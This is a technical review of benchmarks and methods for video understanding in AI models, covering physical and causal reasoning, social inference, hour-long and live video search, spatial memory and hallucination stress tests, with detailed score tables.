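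| Relations | Is the teal gear turning clockwise? | 94.1 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Measurement | Which gear is the slowest? | 90.5 | 49.7 | 46.0 |
| Several steps combined | In which round did a piece move illegally? | 90.4 | 54.6 | 49.8 |
| Counterfactual | Which gears would reverse if the driving gear did? | 84.2 | 45.0 | 39.2 |

Hanif and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models on 100,000 questions. The best, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 55.6% correctly, and the weakest answered 31.2% correctly. Always choosing the most common answer letter would score 28.1%. People averaged 91.5% over the 15 scene types they covered fully. On all 7,720 questions people answered, they scored 91.2% and Qwen3.6-27B scored 61.1%.

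The scores look worse once the fixed answer is taken into account. If a is a model's accuracy and b is the accuracy of the most common letter, the adjusted score is

(a − b) / (1 − b)

This score is 0% for a model that does no better than the fixed answer and 100% for a perfect model. On counterfactual questions, Qwen3.6-27B scores (39.2 − 28.1) / (100 − 28.1), or about 15%, compared with 63% on observation questions. Eight of the eleven models score 6% or less on counterfactuals. In one clip, Qwen3.6-27B measured a leak correctly but answered incorrectly when asked about the same scene without the leak.

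The models use movement. When Hanif and colleagues showed them only the last frame, the adjusted score of Qwen3.8-27B fell from 30.2% to 15.6%. Two of Google's Gemma 4 models fell by about as much, partly because they sometimes refused to answer from a single image. Shuffling 16 frames lowered the scores of the two strongest models in that comparison by about ten points each. Molmo2 lost only six points without the video, so it seems to rely on movement much less.

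In three of the scene types, some clips contain a single rule violation that is not marked on screen. A chess piece makes an illegal move, a section of a flooded grid fills before water could have reached it, or one shape breaks the symmetry of a picture. Of the 301 questions about whether and where a violation occurred, 97 come from clips with one. Qwen3.6-27B correctly reported no violation in 87% of the clips without one, but it missed all 25 illegal chess moves. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next found more violations but also falsely reported them in 86% of the clips without one.

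The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, range from 23.0% to 47.2%. All of them are below the 49% that a program would score by reporting a violation every time, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 97/301, or 32%.

Hanif and colleagues tested no proprietary models. They switched thinking off where possible and limited replies to 16 tokens, which probably lowered scores on questions that need several steps. Molmo2, for example, learned the shell game only when it wrote down the ball's position as it went. The models received different numbers of frames, and the scoring program couldn't read the format of nearly 16% of the replies from the largest Gemma model. The scenes are mostly flat drawings on plain backgrounds.

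The human baseline has weaknesses too. Only one of three people answered each question, and their scores were 88.1%, 88.8% and 97.0%. Hanif and colleagues report that people took a median of 8.9 seconds to watch a clip and answer ten questions. That is barely longer than the average clip, so the figure is probably the time per question. Neither problem comes close to explaining a 30-point gap.

### What caused it, and what would have happened otherwise

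*CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) applies such questions to real footage. The clips average 25 seconds and come from cameras that people wore while cooking, climbing, repairing bikes or playing sports. Sixteen annotators wrote questions about what happened (descriptive), why someone did something or how to reach a goal (planning), what comes next (anticipation), what else could happen in the same scene (hypothetical), and what would have followed if something had gone differently (counterfactual).

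The team then made the questions harder to answer without the video. A language model reworded the questions to remove hints and wrote two versions of the wrong options, and a model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly. The team also discarded about 39% of the questions because a text-only Llama model had answered both versions correctly. The final test has 793 pairs:

| Question type | Pairs | People, % | Gemini 2.5 Flash, % |
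|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 288 | 90.63 | 76.04 |
| Planning | 141 | 83.99 | 68.76 |
| Hypothetical | 67 | 75.92 | 52.23 |
| Counterfactual | 89 | 76.57 | 49.45 |
| Anticipation | 208 | 83.54 | 45.19 |
| All | 793 | 84.78 | 61.66 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, since superseded, was the best of six models, but it received only ten frames per clip and ran with thinking switched off. The gap between models and people is probably smaller than it appears in the table. No volunteer answered both versions of a question, so the human scores seem to count single answers, whereas models had to get both versions right. According to Foss and colleagues, that requirement lowers model scores by 10 to 12%. Without it, the overall gap of 23 points would shrink by roughly a third to a half. Foss and colleagues also dropped questions on which the volunteers' most common answer differed from the answer key, which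 raises the human score.

Anticipation still stands out for its low scores, but these don't necessarily mean that models reason badly about causes. Many anticipation questions depend on small cues, such as how a climber shifts weight before reaching for the next hold, and ten frames may not show them. Some counterfactual questions also depend on perception. One asks whether another ball is available if the player loses this one, which mostly requires spotting the other ball.

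### Answers that no frame shows

Films often leave out the decisive moment and let the audience infer it. ImplicitQA, also known as VRR-QA, consists of multiple-choice questions about such footage that require combining several shots to work out where people are, what they can see or why they act. In *Perception First*, Alavi (2026) entered Gemini 3.1 Pro in a competition based on the benchmark. The model answered each question five times, and its majority answers scored 81.2% on the 172 test questions, compared with 83.0% for people without special expertise. The best open-weight system that Alavi tried scored 58.5%.

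The near-tie overstates how close the model is to human performance, because Alavi lists the human score under the 1,001 validation questions, where the same system scores 5 to 8 points lower than on the test questions. On a sample of 180 validation questions, 20 from each of nine categories, Gemini averaged 73.9% with one answer per question, compared with a human average of 85.6% over the same categories. Going by those figures, the gap is about 12 points, although voting over several answers might close some of it.

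Gemini correctly answered 19 of the 20 questions about causes and motives, and all 20 about social relationships. It did worst on relative depth, viewpoint and counting, scoring 60% on each. Alavi read the model's written reasoning on its 47 errors and found that the deductions were almost always valid but started from a misperception, such as which of two people stood closer to the camera.

Alavi concludes that perception limits the score, and attempts to improve the reasoning support this. Prompting Gemini to work through the visual cues for depth one by one lowered its test score by 5.8 points. Having an open model describe the clip before it received the question lowered its score by 9.3 points, probably because the description left out the detail the question was about. The near-perfect score on motives is weaker evidence because it rests on 20 questions, and because films follow conventions,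 so a model might guess why a character slams a door without following the scene.

### Feelings, needs and timing

*PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of how well models understand people, built from 630 recorded social situations. One AI agent proposed each question and its answer, a second answered the question without seeing the first agent's answer, and a third checked the work of both. The team dropped questions that still failed after two revisions, and five researchers with a background in psychology had to approve the rest unanimously. Of the 1,000 questions, 890 are multiple-choice and 110 are open-ended.

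Five people answered 300 of the questions and got 85.3% right. The table gives their scores alongside those of two models that answered the full set. The last row is an average that weights the eight abilities equally, which puts people at 84.8%.

| Ability | People, % | Gemini 3.6 Flash, % | Claude Opus 5, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking speech, gaze and gestures to the right person | 91.9 | 93.8 | 91.9 |
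| Inferring mental states and their causes | 82.8 | 82.2 | 79.8 |
| Inferring what support someone wants | 80.6 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| Judging when to respond, wait or hold back | 79.4 | 66.7 | 54.2 |
| Choosing what to say | 87.0 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Choosing what to do | 85.1 | 93.6 | 89.4 |
| Using earlier conversations and preferences | 82.5 | 96.7 | 95.1 |
| Respecting risks, boundaries and consent | 89.2 | 93.2 | 89.0 |
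| Average | 84.8 | 85.7 | 82.3 |

The best models and people score about the same on questions about mental states. Gemini scores well above people on choosing an action and on remembering earlier conversations, where a model has the record in its input. The human scores are based on 31 to 47 questions per ability, so differences of a few points mean little. The questions may also favour models, because the team kept a question only if AI agents could agree on its answer.

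Timing is the exception. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the best score, answering 48 of 72 questions correctly. For 66 of the questions, at least one of eight proprietary models answered correctly, but a vote among the eight scored only 57.6% because models often picked the same wrong option.

Hu and colleagues also scored the reasons that models gave. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, compared each explanation with the researchers' notes on what the clip shows. The score for a question is

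answer × reason given × support × logic / 1.2²

Each score is the product of four parts. The answer earns between 0 and 1, and the model gets 1 for giving a reason or 0 for giving none. The reason's support from the clip and its logic each earn up to 1.2, with 1.0 for an adequate explanation, so a correct answer with adequate reasons gets 1 out of 1.44, or 69% of full credit. Gemini 3.6 Flash dropped from 85.7% to 80.0% on this measure. Across all 17 models, the clip weakly supported or contradicted the reasons for half of the correct timing answers, compared with 8% of correct answers to other single-choice questions. Psychology experts agreed with 90% of the grader's decisions, but they could read its justifications first, which may have swayed them.

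Which model scored higher also depended on the question format. On questions about what support a person wants, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 87.1% and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.8% when the questions were multiple-choice, but Gemini scored 57.1% and Claude 78.6% when they were open-ended. Gemini usually gave part of the right answer. Claude's open-ended answers were about three times as long, so they covered more, although a model used as a grader may also score longer answers higher.

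PsycheMME has no separate score for false-belief tasks, the classic test of whether someone can distinguish another person's beliefs from their own. Suppose a housemate moves the knife from behind the fruit bowl to the sink while the cook is out of the room. A viewer who understands what the cook believes expects the cook to look behind the bowl, while a model that tracks only the knife would predict that the cook goes to the sink. General scores on feelings and motives don't show whether a model could make this distinction.

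### Knowledge from text or a model of events?

A model asked why a cook in a video stopped chopping could answer from what it has read about smoke in kitchens, or it could work out from the clip what made the cook stop. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes to correct answers, and they use different controls to find out.

Some researchers test whether models rely on text knowledge by removing the video. Hu and colleagues gave the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 only the questions and answer options of PsycheMME, and it still scored 64.0%, compared with 76.5% with the full input. Adding a transcript of the speech raised the score to 67.0%, while adding frames without speech raised it to 73.4%. With the transcript and a single image from the middle of the clip, the model scored 72.3%. Using the full video instead of one image therefore added about four points, and much of the model's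 apparent understanding of people required no images.

A stricter control pairs clips that look almost the same but have opposite answers. Krojer, Komeili and colleagues (2025) collected 55,000 questions of this kind in *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*. *Leaderboard*, run by Meta's AI research group FAIR, scores models on these pairs and on two other benchmarks, IntPhys 2 and CausalVQA, whose held-out answers it keeps private so that nobody can train on them.

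The evidence that models represent events comes from controls that keep the question the same but degrade the video. In GRIP-V, a random number generator sets the colours, speeds and order of events, so no text could reveal which gear is slowest in a given clip. Models did much worse with one frame or with shuffled frames, which means they used information from the sequence itself. The best model's accuracy on observation and relations, around 70%, is hard to explain otherwise.

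Removing every question that a text-only model can guess also has a drawback, because people use general knowledge to understand videos too. The remaining questions involve an unusual number of surprising events, so the test may underrate a model that understands ordinary ones.

Models fail most clearly on surprising events, but the cause is uncertain. Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to training data that show mostly possible events, which lead models to choose an ordinary interpretation even when the clip contradicts it. LLaVA-OneVision-2's tendency to label every event possible fits this explanation, as do the missed chess moves. Models may instead miss the crucial moment, since at one frame per second a ball can pass through a brick between two frames. Giving models an accurate written description of each clip could distinguish the two explanations, as it did for hidden-state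 puzzles, which Gemini 3.1 Pro solved perfectly from text but failed on video. The captions that Wang and colleagues supplied can't do this, because a small video language model wrote them and may have missed the same moment.

Some researchers check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) presents over 3,000 questions about images and videos, each with a diagram in which experts have marked what depends on what. It scores models on how closely their written reasoning follows the diagram. *CaST-Bench* (2026) requires models to identify the times and places in the video that make up the chain of causes, and reports that accurate chains lead to better answers. Both measures can expose lucky guesses, but a good explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

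### Learning by predicting video

One way to rule out knowledge learned from text is to train a model without text. Meta's V-JEPA and its successor V-JEPA 2 learn by predicting missing parts of videos. They predict the features an encoder would compute for the missing part rather than its pixels, so they don't have to reproduce the exact pattern of every leaf or shadow.

Such a model can't answer a question in words, so researchers measure its surprise. They cut a clip into overlapping windows of 16 to 32 frames. For each window, the model predicts the later part from the earlier part, and the surprise is the distance between the prediction and what actually follows:

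surprise = distance(predicted features, actual features)

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states this method's assumption that a model whose predictions capture real physics should have lower prediction error on possible clips than on impossible ones. Prediction error also depends on things like lighting and clutter, so the fairest comparison is between two clips that differ only in the event that violates physics. Even drifting clouds can change the error, and IntPhys 2 includes a small set of near-identical clips for measuring the effect of such small differences.

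Bordes and colleagues, who also work at Meta, compared several such models with language models on their test and on the original IntPhys, which has much simpler scenes:

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys, % | IntPhys 2, main set, % | IntPhys 2, held-out set, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Features | 98.30 | 53.75 | 54.65 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features | 87.22 | 57.51 | 56.40 |
| Cosmos, 4 billion parameters (Nvidia) | Compressed video | 85.42 | 49.41 | 48.84 |
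| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.40 | 53.75 | 53.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Words | 56.39 | 55.63 | 56.10 |
| People | | not listed | 96.44 | 92.44 |

The IntPhys column is the best evidence for learning by prediction. V-JEPA, which had no text to draw on, was right 98% of the time on scenes where Gemini 2.5 Flash was close to guessing. Its features also keep information about time that other encoders lose. For example, a probe could use them to tell whether a clip was playing forwards or backwards. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) trained probes on the features of a video-predicting model to separate possible from impossible IntPhys clips. The results suggest that two or three directions among those features account for most of the difference between the two kinds of clip, though the labelled set has only 360 clips, 72 of them for testing.

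V-JEPA loses almost all of its advantage in realistic scenes with a moving camera. V-JEPA 2 has the highest score of any model on IntPhys 2, but it leads Gemini by only one clip on the held-out set. The method of measurement may explain part of the drop. IntPhys 2 hides objects for longer than the older tests do, and a model that processes 16 frames at a time needs the object's last appearance to fall within those frames. Spacing the frames further apart would cover more time but make the movement jerky and harder to predict.

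## What changes when a video lasts for hours or is still running?

Most clips that test a model's understanding of physics and causes last under a minute, so the model can take in nearly all of a clip at a fairly high frame rate. With a film, a lecture or a day of footage from a wearable camera, it has to skip most of the video. With a live camera, the user asks a question before the rest of the video has been recorded.

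### Why length is a difficulty of its own

The average video in LVBench, a benchmark for long-video understanding, lasts 4,101 seconds, or about 68 minutes. At Gemini's default settings, a video of that length comes to 287,000 tokens, more than Qwen3-VL can accept. An eight-hour video would come to two million tokens, about twice what Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts.

Sampling fewer frames saves tokens but misses events. In *Deep Video Discovery*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on long videos by giving it 256 evenly spaced frames from each. For the average LVBench video, that is one frame every 16 seconds, so a two-second event has a one in eight chance of appearing in the sample.

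Many questions about long videos depend on several events, and then the chances multiply. If the answer needs k moments at unrelated times, lasting d₁ to d_k seconds, and the software samples f frames per second, the chance of catching them all is the product of the separate chances:

P(all k moments) = min(1, d₁ × f) × … × min(1, d_k × f)

If a video is sampled at one frame every 16 seconds, an eight-second event has a 50% chance of appearing in the sampled frames, and three such events have a one-in-eight chance of all appearing. Counting how often a cook washed their hands during a two-hour shift may require a dozen such events to appear.

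Sending every frame doesn't fully solve the problem either. Meng and colleagues point out that long videos contain many redundant frames while the decisive evidence may appear only briefly, so the model has to find a few useful frames among thousands. Zhang, Jia and colleagues cite signs that models also follow instructions less well and reason less clearly as videos get longer and denser.

### Longer windows, compression and stored notes

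The simplest way to handle an hours-long video is to use a longer context window. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the LVBench videos at one frame per second, or one every two seconds when a video would not fit. It answered 84.1% of the questions correctly in a single pass. The drawback is that this method uses many tokens.

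Another answer is to compress the older parts of the video. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StreamDLM*, describe a model for live video that works within 32,768 tokens however long the video runs. It compresses in four steps:

1. It keeps the most recent frames whole.
2. When an older stretch leaves this recent window, it drops some of that stretch's frames at regular intervals.
3. It divides the visual tokens of each remaining frame into runs of neighbours and keeps one token from each run.
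4. When the store of old tokens is full, it merges the two adjacent stretches that are most alike and compresses them again.

In the third step, the program keeps the token that differs most from the average of its run. If vᵢ is the list of numbers that the network has computed for token i, and v̄ is the average over the run, it keeps the i with the largest

‖vᵢ − v̄‖²

If a run covers a bare worktop and the tip of a knife, the knife is kept, but if it covers both a knife and an onion, one of them is lost.

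Compression added little beyond keeping a longer stretch of recent video. On questions about the past in the live-video test OVBench, the model scored 62.6% when it kept only the last four seconds, 68.4% when it kept the last 80 seconds, and 69.1% with the full method. Keeping more history also lowered the score on questions about what is on screen now in OVO-Bench, another live-video test, from 75.0% with the last four seconds to 71.1%.

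A third answer is to take notes. *Deep Video Discovery* describes a system that cuts a video into five-second clips, samples two frames per second, and has OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write a caption for each clip, which yields 720 captions for an hour of video. GPT-4.1 also keeps a running register of the people and objects in the video, with their appearance, actions and the times they appear. A second network turns each caption into a list of numbers, so that a program can find the captions closest in meaning to a query. The system also keeps the frames themselves, because captions leave things out.

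### Searching the video

With such a store in place, a model can look for evidence instead of taking in the whole video. In *Deep Video Discovery* the searcher is o3, which receives the question and a list of three tools:

| Tool | What o3 supplies | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Global browse | The user's question | The register, and a summary of relevant events based on frames from the whole video |
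| Clip search | A query in its own words | The captions closest in meaning (16 by default), with their times |
| Frame inspect | A start time, an end time and a question | An answer based on up to 50 frames from that stretch |

o3 then works in a loop. It reasons about what it knows and what is missing, picks a tool and its settings, reads the result, and adds it to the record. The loop ends when o3 decides to answer or after 15 steps.

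Suppose the kitchen scene is part of a two-hour recording and the user asks where the knife was when the oil began to smoke. A clip search for "smoke from a pan" might return a caption at 1:12:40. Frame inspect on the ten seconds around it shows smoke but no knife. Frame inspect on the twenty seconds before that shows the hand putting the knife behind the fruit bowl, and o3 answers.

The time range also sets the frame rate. Because the system stores two frames per second and inspects at most 50 per request, it samples a 25-second range at the full rate but a ten-minute range at one frame every 12 seconds. No request can exceed two frames per second, so the search can miss very brief events.

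The system scored 74.2% on LVBench, compared with 57.1% for o3 with its 256 frames. Part of the gain comes from GPT-4.1, whose captions drew on far more frames than o3 alone received. To see what each tool contributes, Zhang, Jia and colleagues removed them one at a time, using a cheaper captioning model and adding transcripts:

| Tools available | LVBench, % |
|---|---|
| All three | 71.9 |
| No global browse | 69.0 |
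| No frame inspect | 63.5 |
| No clip search | 59.6 |

The model that directs the search matters more than the other models in the system. With the better captions and transcripts, the system scored 76.0% with o3 directing the search, 70.2% with the smaller o4-mini and 62.3% with GPT-4o. GPT-4o followed the same short pattern of one or two searches and one or two inspections on 91.4% of questions, and tended to answer too soon.

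o3 had the opposite problem. Most of its failures came when it searched the captions more than three times in a row without reaching a conclusion, for example because no caption mentioned what it was looking for. *Active Video Perception* (2025) avoids this trap by doing without captions. Its agent plans what to look at, observes that part of the video directly, and reflects on whether it has enough evidence. The method helped most with understanding events, locating moments and summarising, which often require evidence from distant parts of a video.

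An agent that sees the multiple-choice options could also search for support for one of them instead of looking for the answer. To test this, Piercy and colleagues withheld the options from three search systems until the last step. On all six benchmarks, the scores were within 3.4 points of those from searches that had the options from the start. The options therefore help the model choose its answer much more than they help it search.

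### Google's version of the loop

On 1 September 2026, Google built this kind of search into Gemini 3.7 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. The model decides which part of the video to load, at what speed, and whether to use the frames, the sound or the transcript (Doshi and Lučić, 2026, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*). It can also resample a short stretch at a higher frame rate to catch rapid motion. Developers switch the feature on with one setting.

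Doshi and Lučić report up to 88% fewer tokens, up to 66% lower cost and up to 7% better accuracy. These maximums don't all come from the same test. PPC Land's *Google cuts Gemini video analysis tokens by up to 88%* (2026) lists the values in Google's charts for Gemini 3.7 Flash:

| Benchmark | Tokens per question, fixed input | Tokens per question, search | Accuracy, fixed input, % | Accuracy, search, % |
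|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva (complex reasoning) | 80,900 | 33,600 | 73.7 | 79.0 |
| 1H-VideoQA (long video) | 397,600 | 47,700 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| LVBench (long video) | 300,300 | 36,000 | 85.1 | 88.6 |

The 88% saving comes from the two long-video tests. The 7% gain comes from Minerva, where accuracy rose by 5.3 points (7.2% of the earlier score) and token use fell by 58%. The 66% figure does not appear in any of the charts. On 1H-VideoQA, the cost per question fell by about 60%, from roughly $0.25 to $0.10. PPC Land suggests that cost falls less than token use because a search makes the model write more reasoning, and output tokens cost more than input tokens (five times as much on Gemini 3.6 Flash).

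Google chose the benchmarks and ran the tests itself. The baseline samples one frame per second, so a developer who already samples fewer frames would save less. Google published no response times, and a loop that loads one stretch of video after another may well be slower than a single pass.

### Hour-long tests, then and now

*Caption-once, Frames-on-Demand* (2026) describes how LVBench works. Its 103 YouTube videos total 117 hours, and each question comes with the shortest stretch of video that contains the evidence. There are 1,549 questions, and guessing would get 25% of them right. Scores have risen quickly:

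| System | LVBench, % |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 48.9 |
| o3, 256 frames (2025) | 57.1 |
| Deep Video Discovery (2025) | 74.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, single pass (2026) | 84.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, single pass (2026) | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, search (2026) | 88.6 |

A newer model with a long context window now beats the 2025 search system without searching, although in 2025 search looked like the way to make models accurate on long video. Google's own version of search adds 3.5 points on this test, but its larger benefit is that it uses fewer tokens.

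LVBench is also a flawed benchmark. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 40.4% without the video. Piercy and colleagues had 34 annotators recheck the questions, and the annotators changed the answers to 313 of the 1,530 answerable ones, rewriting the text of 219 and choosing a different option for the other 94. Because of those 94, a perfect model would lose about six points on the published key, which leaves little room above 88.6%. The errors can also change rankings. One proprietary search system trailed Gemini 3.6 Flash by two points on the published key but led it by more than one on the corrected key.

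*HourVideo* (Chandrasegaran, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) has proved harder. It has 12,976 five-option questions about 500 first-person videos of 20 minutes to two hours. Human experts scored 85.0%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model at the time, scored 37.3%. In the 2026 audit by Song and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 still scored near 25%. The two model scores come from different samples and settings, so they don't show a decline, but they suggest that scores on HourVideo have not risen as they have on LVBench. One likely reason is that HourVideo includes tracking, summaries and routes from room to room, where the evidence is spread out and a search may find no single stretch that contains the answer.

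### Searching beyond the video

Some questions can't be answered from the video alone. In *VideoGAIA* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model has to identify something in a clip and then find a fact about it on the web. One clip shows red bodywork, Honda branding and an engine part called an RC Valve, and the answer depends on the engine's size. ByteDance's Seed2.0-Pro searched the web and found two motorcycles that fit, the CR125 and the CR250. It looked at the clip again but found no legible marking. A second web search showed that their exhaust pipes differ, so it checked the pipe in the clip and correctly answered 249 cc. Claude Opus 4.8 misread a blurred patch as "125 cc" and did not check further.

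The benchmark has 271 such tasks with short open-ended answers. The clips average only 35 seconds, so length is rarely the problem. A model starts with 20 frames spread over the clip and has up to 40 steps, in which it can search the web, read a page, or request up to 20 more frames from any part of the clip. It gets no audio.

None of the 20 models reached 60%. Seed2.0-Pro scored 58.3%, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus 56.1%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 54.6%, GPT-5.5 53.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 36.9%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 48.0%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

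How Zhang, Yao and colleagues selected the tasks affects both the scores and the ranking. They dropped every task that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 could answer without tools. The remaining tasks were hard for those three models by design, and the filter did not use the three top-ranked models. Three people checked each remaining task by solving it from scratch, but the benchmark has no human score for comparison.

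Zhang, Yao and colleagues identified the main cause of each of 615 wrong answers from five of the models. Misreading the video was the most common cause for every model, at 37% to 48% of errors, ahead of failing to find the right web page. A model that misidentifies the object at the start then searches for the wrong thing. More searching didn't make up for such mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 2,557 tool calls, nine in ten of them web searches, but scored slightly lower than GPT-5.5, which made 262.

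### Answering while the video is still running

An assistant built into glasses has to answer questions while the video is still recording. When the wearer asks where the knife is, the model has only the frames up to that moment, and the right answer at twenty seconds may be wrong at forty-five. Some requests also can't be answered yet. If the wearer is cooking and says "tell me when the oil starts to smoke", the model has to stay silent for perhaps half a minute, without raising a false alarm, and then speak promptly, because a delay could lead to a fire.

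A model watching a live video should stay silent most of the time, which makes it hard to train a model to decide when to answer. StreamDLM's training data contain 9.52 million moments labelled "wait" and 1.40 million labelled "answer". A model that never answered would be right 87% of the time, so Wang, Wu and colleagues give the two kinds of moment equal total weight in the loss.

Their model decides before it writes anything. It computes one score for waiting, z_wait, and one for answering, z_answer, and turns them into a probability:

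p(answer) = exp(z_answer) / (exp(z_wait) + exp(z_answer))

If this is above one half, the model starts its answer. Otherwise it processes the next frames and decides again. Making the decision part of the answer worked badly, because during training the model could use words from the answer as a hint that it was time to answer. That version scored 0.4% on questions where the model must choose when to answer, compared with 48.4% for the separate decision after the same amount of training.

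StreamDLM is also built to reply quickly. Most language models write one token at a time, but StreamDLM fills in four at once over several passes. It adds newly arrived frames only between these groups of four, so a long answer can reflect events that happen while the model is giving it. The 8-billion-parameter version begins to reply after about a tenth of a second on one graphics processor.

OVO-Bench asks about the past, about the present, and about events that have yet to happen when the question arrives. StreamingBench has one part on understanding the video as it unfolds and another, called proactive output, on speaking at the right moment. The last column of the table measures timing alone, with an F1 score on OVO-Bench questions:

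| Model | OVO-Bench, % | StreamingBench, real time, % | StreamingBench, proactive, % | Timing, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamDLM, 8 billion parameters | 68.7 | 83.1 | 65.6 | 36.1 |
| AURA, 8 billion | 65.3 | 83.2 | 36.4 | 11.1 |
| MOSS-VL-Realtime, 11 billion | 58.6 | 81.2 | 49.2 | 29.6 |
| VideoChat3, 4 billion | 58.5 | 81.9 | 14.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion (not built for live video) | 46.8 | 74.1 | 52.8 | 14.3 |
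| VideoLLM-online, 8 billion (2024) | 21.1 | 36.0 | 3.9 | 6.9 |

The 2026 live models score within two points of each other on describing what is happening now, but their scores on when to speak differ widely, and even the best of these is low. StreamDLM's developers compiled the comparison, which includes no proprietary models and no human scores.

### Remembering where things were

A wearable assistant also has to remember things that are no longer in view. If someone walks past a lift and then asks where it is, the answer is "behind you", although the current frame doesn't show it. *Keep It in Mind* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces UCS-Bench to test this kind of memory, with 8,114 questions about 532 first-person videos that average 20 minutes and total more than 170 hours. Each question is asked at a set time, and the model can use only the video up to that point. Some questions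 are asked twice and have a different right answer the second time because the wearer or the object has moved. For more than 40% of the questions, the evidence was last visible over 30 seconds earlier.

| System | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| People | 91.0 |
| DirectMe with Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 50.5 |
| InternVL3, 38 billion | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, on its own | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 | 43.7 |
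| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.2 |
| VideoChat-Online (built for live video) | 37.5 |
| Random answers | 25.7 |

The proprietary models received at most 50 frames, or about one every 24 seconds for a video of average length, so their scores probably understate what they could do. Google and OpenAI have since replaced both models. The three models built for live video did worse than the general ones, even though they received a frame every second.

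The researchers' own system, DirectMe, stores its memory as a map. It uses existing programs to estimate the depth of each scene, the camera's position and the tracks of objects, then records where each object is in a fixed set of coordinates. When a question arrives, it retrieves the relevant objects and converts their positions into directions and distances from where the wearer now stands. This is the same change of viewpoint as in the example of the cyclist and the runner. The map raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 44.0% to 50.2%, while written descriptions of each scene raised it only to 44.5%.

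Every system that Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested at different gaps between evidence and question became less accurate as the gap grew. DirectMe's accuracy fell more slowly than the others', especially beyond three minutes. In 500 of its failures, the most common cause was losing track of an object (40%), followed by misjudging where objects were relative to the wearer (23%). It retrieved the wrong part of its memory in 20% of the failures and reasoned wrongly from the right evidence in 17%, so better retrieval would address only about a fifth of them.

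## Do models report what they saw or what they expected to see?

A wearable assistant that retrieves the right stretch of video can still describe something the video doesn't show. Its answer depends on both the frames and what the model learned in training about things like kitchens and candles. When the two conflict, the model may describe what usually happens instead of what the frames show, which is one common form of hallucination.

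### How an expectation can outweigh the frames

A video language model chooses each word by its probability given the frames, the question and the words so far. For two rival answers A and B, the rules of probability split the odds into two factors:

P(A | frames, text) / P(B | frames, text) = [P(A | text) / P(B | text)] × [P(frames | A, text) / P(frames | B, text)]

The odds a model gives answer A over answer B depend on what it expects before seeing any frames and on how much better the frames fit A than B. Suppose someone plays a kitchen clip backwards, so that smoke sinks into the pan. The text alone might favour "the smoke rises" by 200 to 1, while blurry frames favour "the smoke sinks" by 20 to 1. Dividing 200 by 20 leaves odds of 10 to 1 for "rises", so the model gives that answer.

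The formula is only a way to think about the problem, because a neural network doesn't compute these two factors separately. A model is at fault when it gives clear frames too little weight, not merely when it has expectations. Ordinary videos rarely expose this fault, because the smoke in them rises, as the model expects. Researchers therefore alter videos so that the frames contradict the expectation.

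### Videos that break the pattern

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* describes five tests on 12 models, none newer than 2025. The human scores come from five students tested on smaller samples.

Two of the tests have little to do with expectations. In one, models had to name camera movements and did about as well as chance. In the other, researchers replaced each frame with four frames, each showing about a fifth of the picture in thin strips on a black background. People kept 97% of their correct answers to temporal questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 11%. In a related test with still images, Gemini scored 40% when the quarters of a picture appeared one after another and 76% when they appeared side by side in one frame. It could use the quarters but had trouble combining them across time.

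The other three tests set the frames against an expectation:

| Task | People, % | Gemini 2.5 Pro, % | Other models, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a false claim about the video | 89.6 | 78.9 | 25.5–48.1 |
| Give the order of steps in a reordered cooking video | 94.9 | 69.1 | 13.6–24.5 |
| Recognise that a cooking question has no answer because the video is black | 100.0 | 9.3 | 14.2–56.8 |
| Do the same when the video is about something else | 96.1 | 72.4 | 17.1–27.8 |
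| Notice a spatial anomaly (added object, changed colours, noise) | 93.0 | 91.3 | 10.4–92.5 |
| Notice a temporal anomaly (shuffled frames, mixed scenes, a cut of several seconds) | 97.0 | 30.6 | 1.7–15.7 |
| Choose the right sequence after someone removed a segment | 82.0 | 70.0 | 19.0–64.0 |

When the models made errors in the cooking tests, they usually gave the answer that would have been right for the original, unaltered recipe. Such answers made up between 56% and 70% of their errors, compared with 2.6% of people's errors. Gemini did worse on longer black videos, scoring 9.3% at ten seconds and 1.0% at 45 seconds.

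Larger models noticed more spatial anomalies but showed almost no improvement on temporal ones. Qwen2.5-VL noticed 19.3% of the spatial anomalies with 7 billion parameters and 56.2% with 72 billion. On temporal anomalies, the two versions scored 2.9% and 2.8%, and Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, scored 3.1%.

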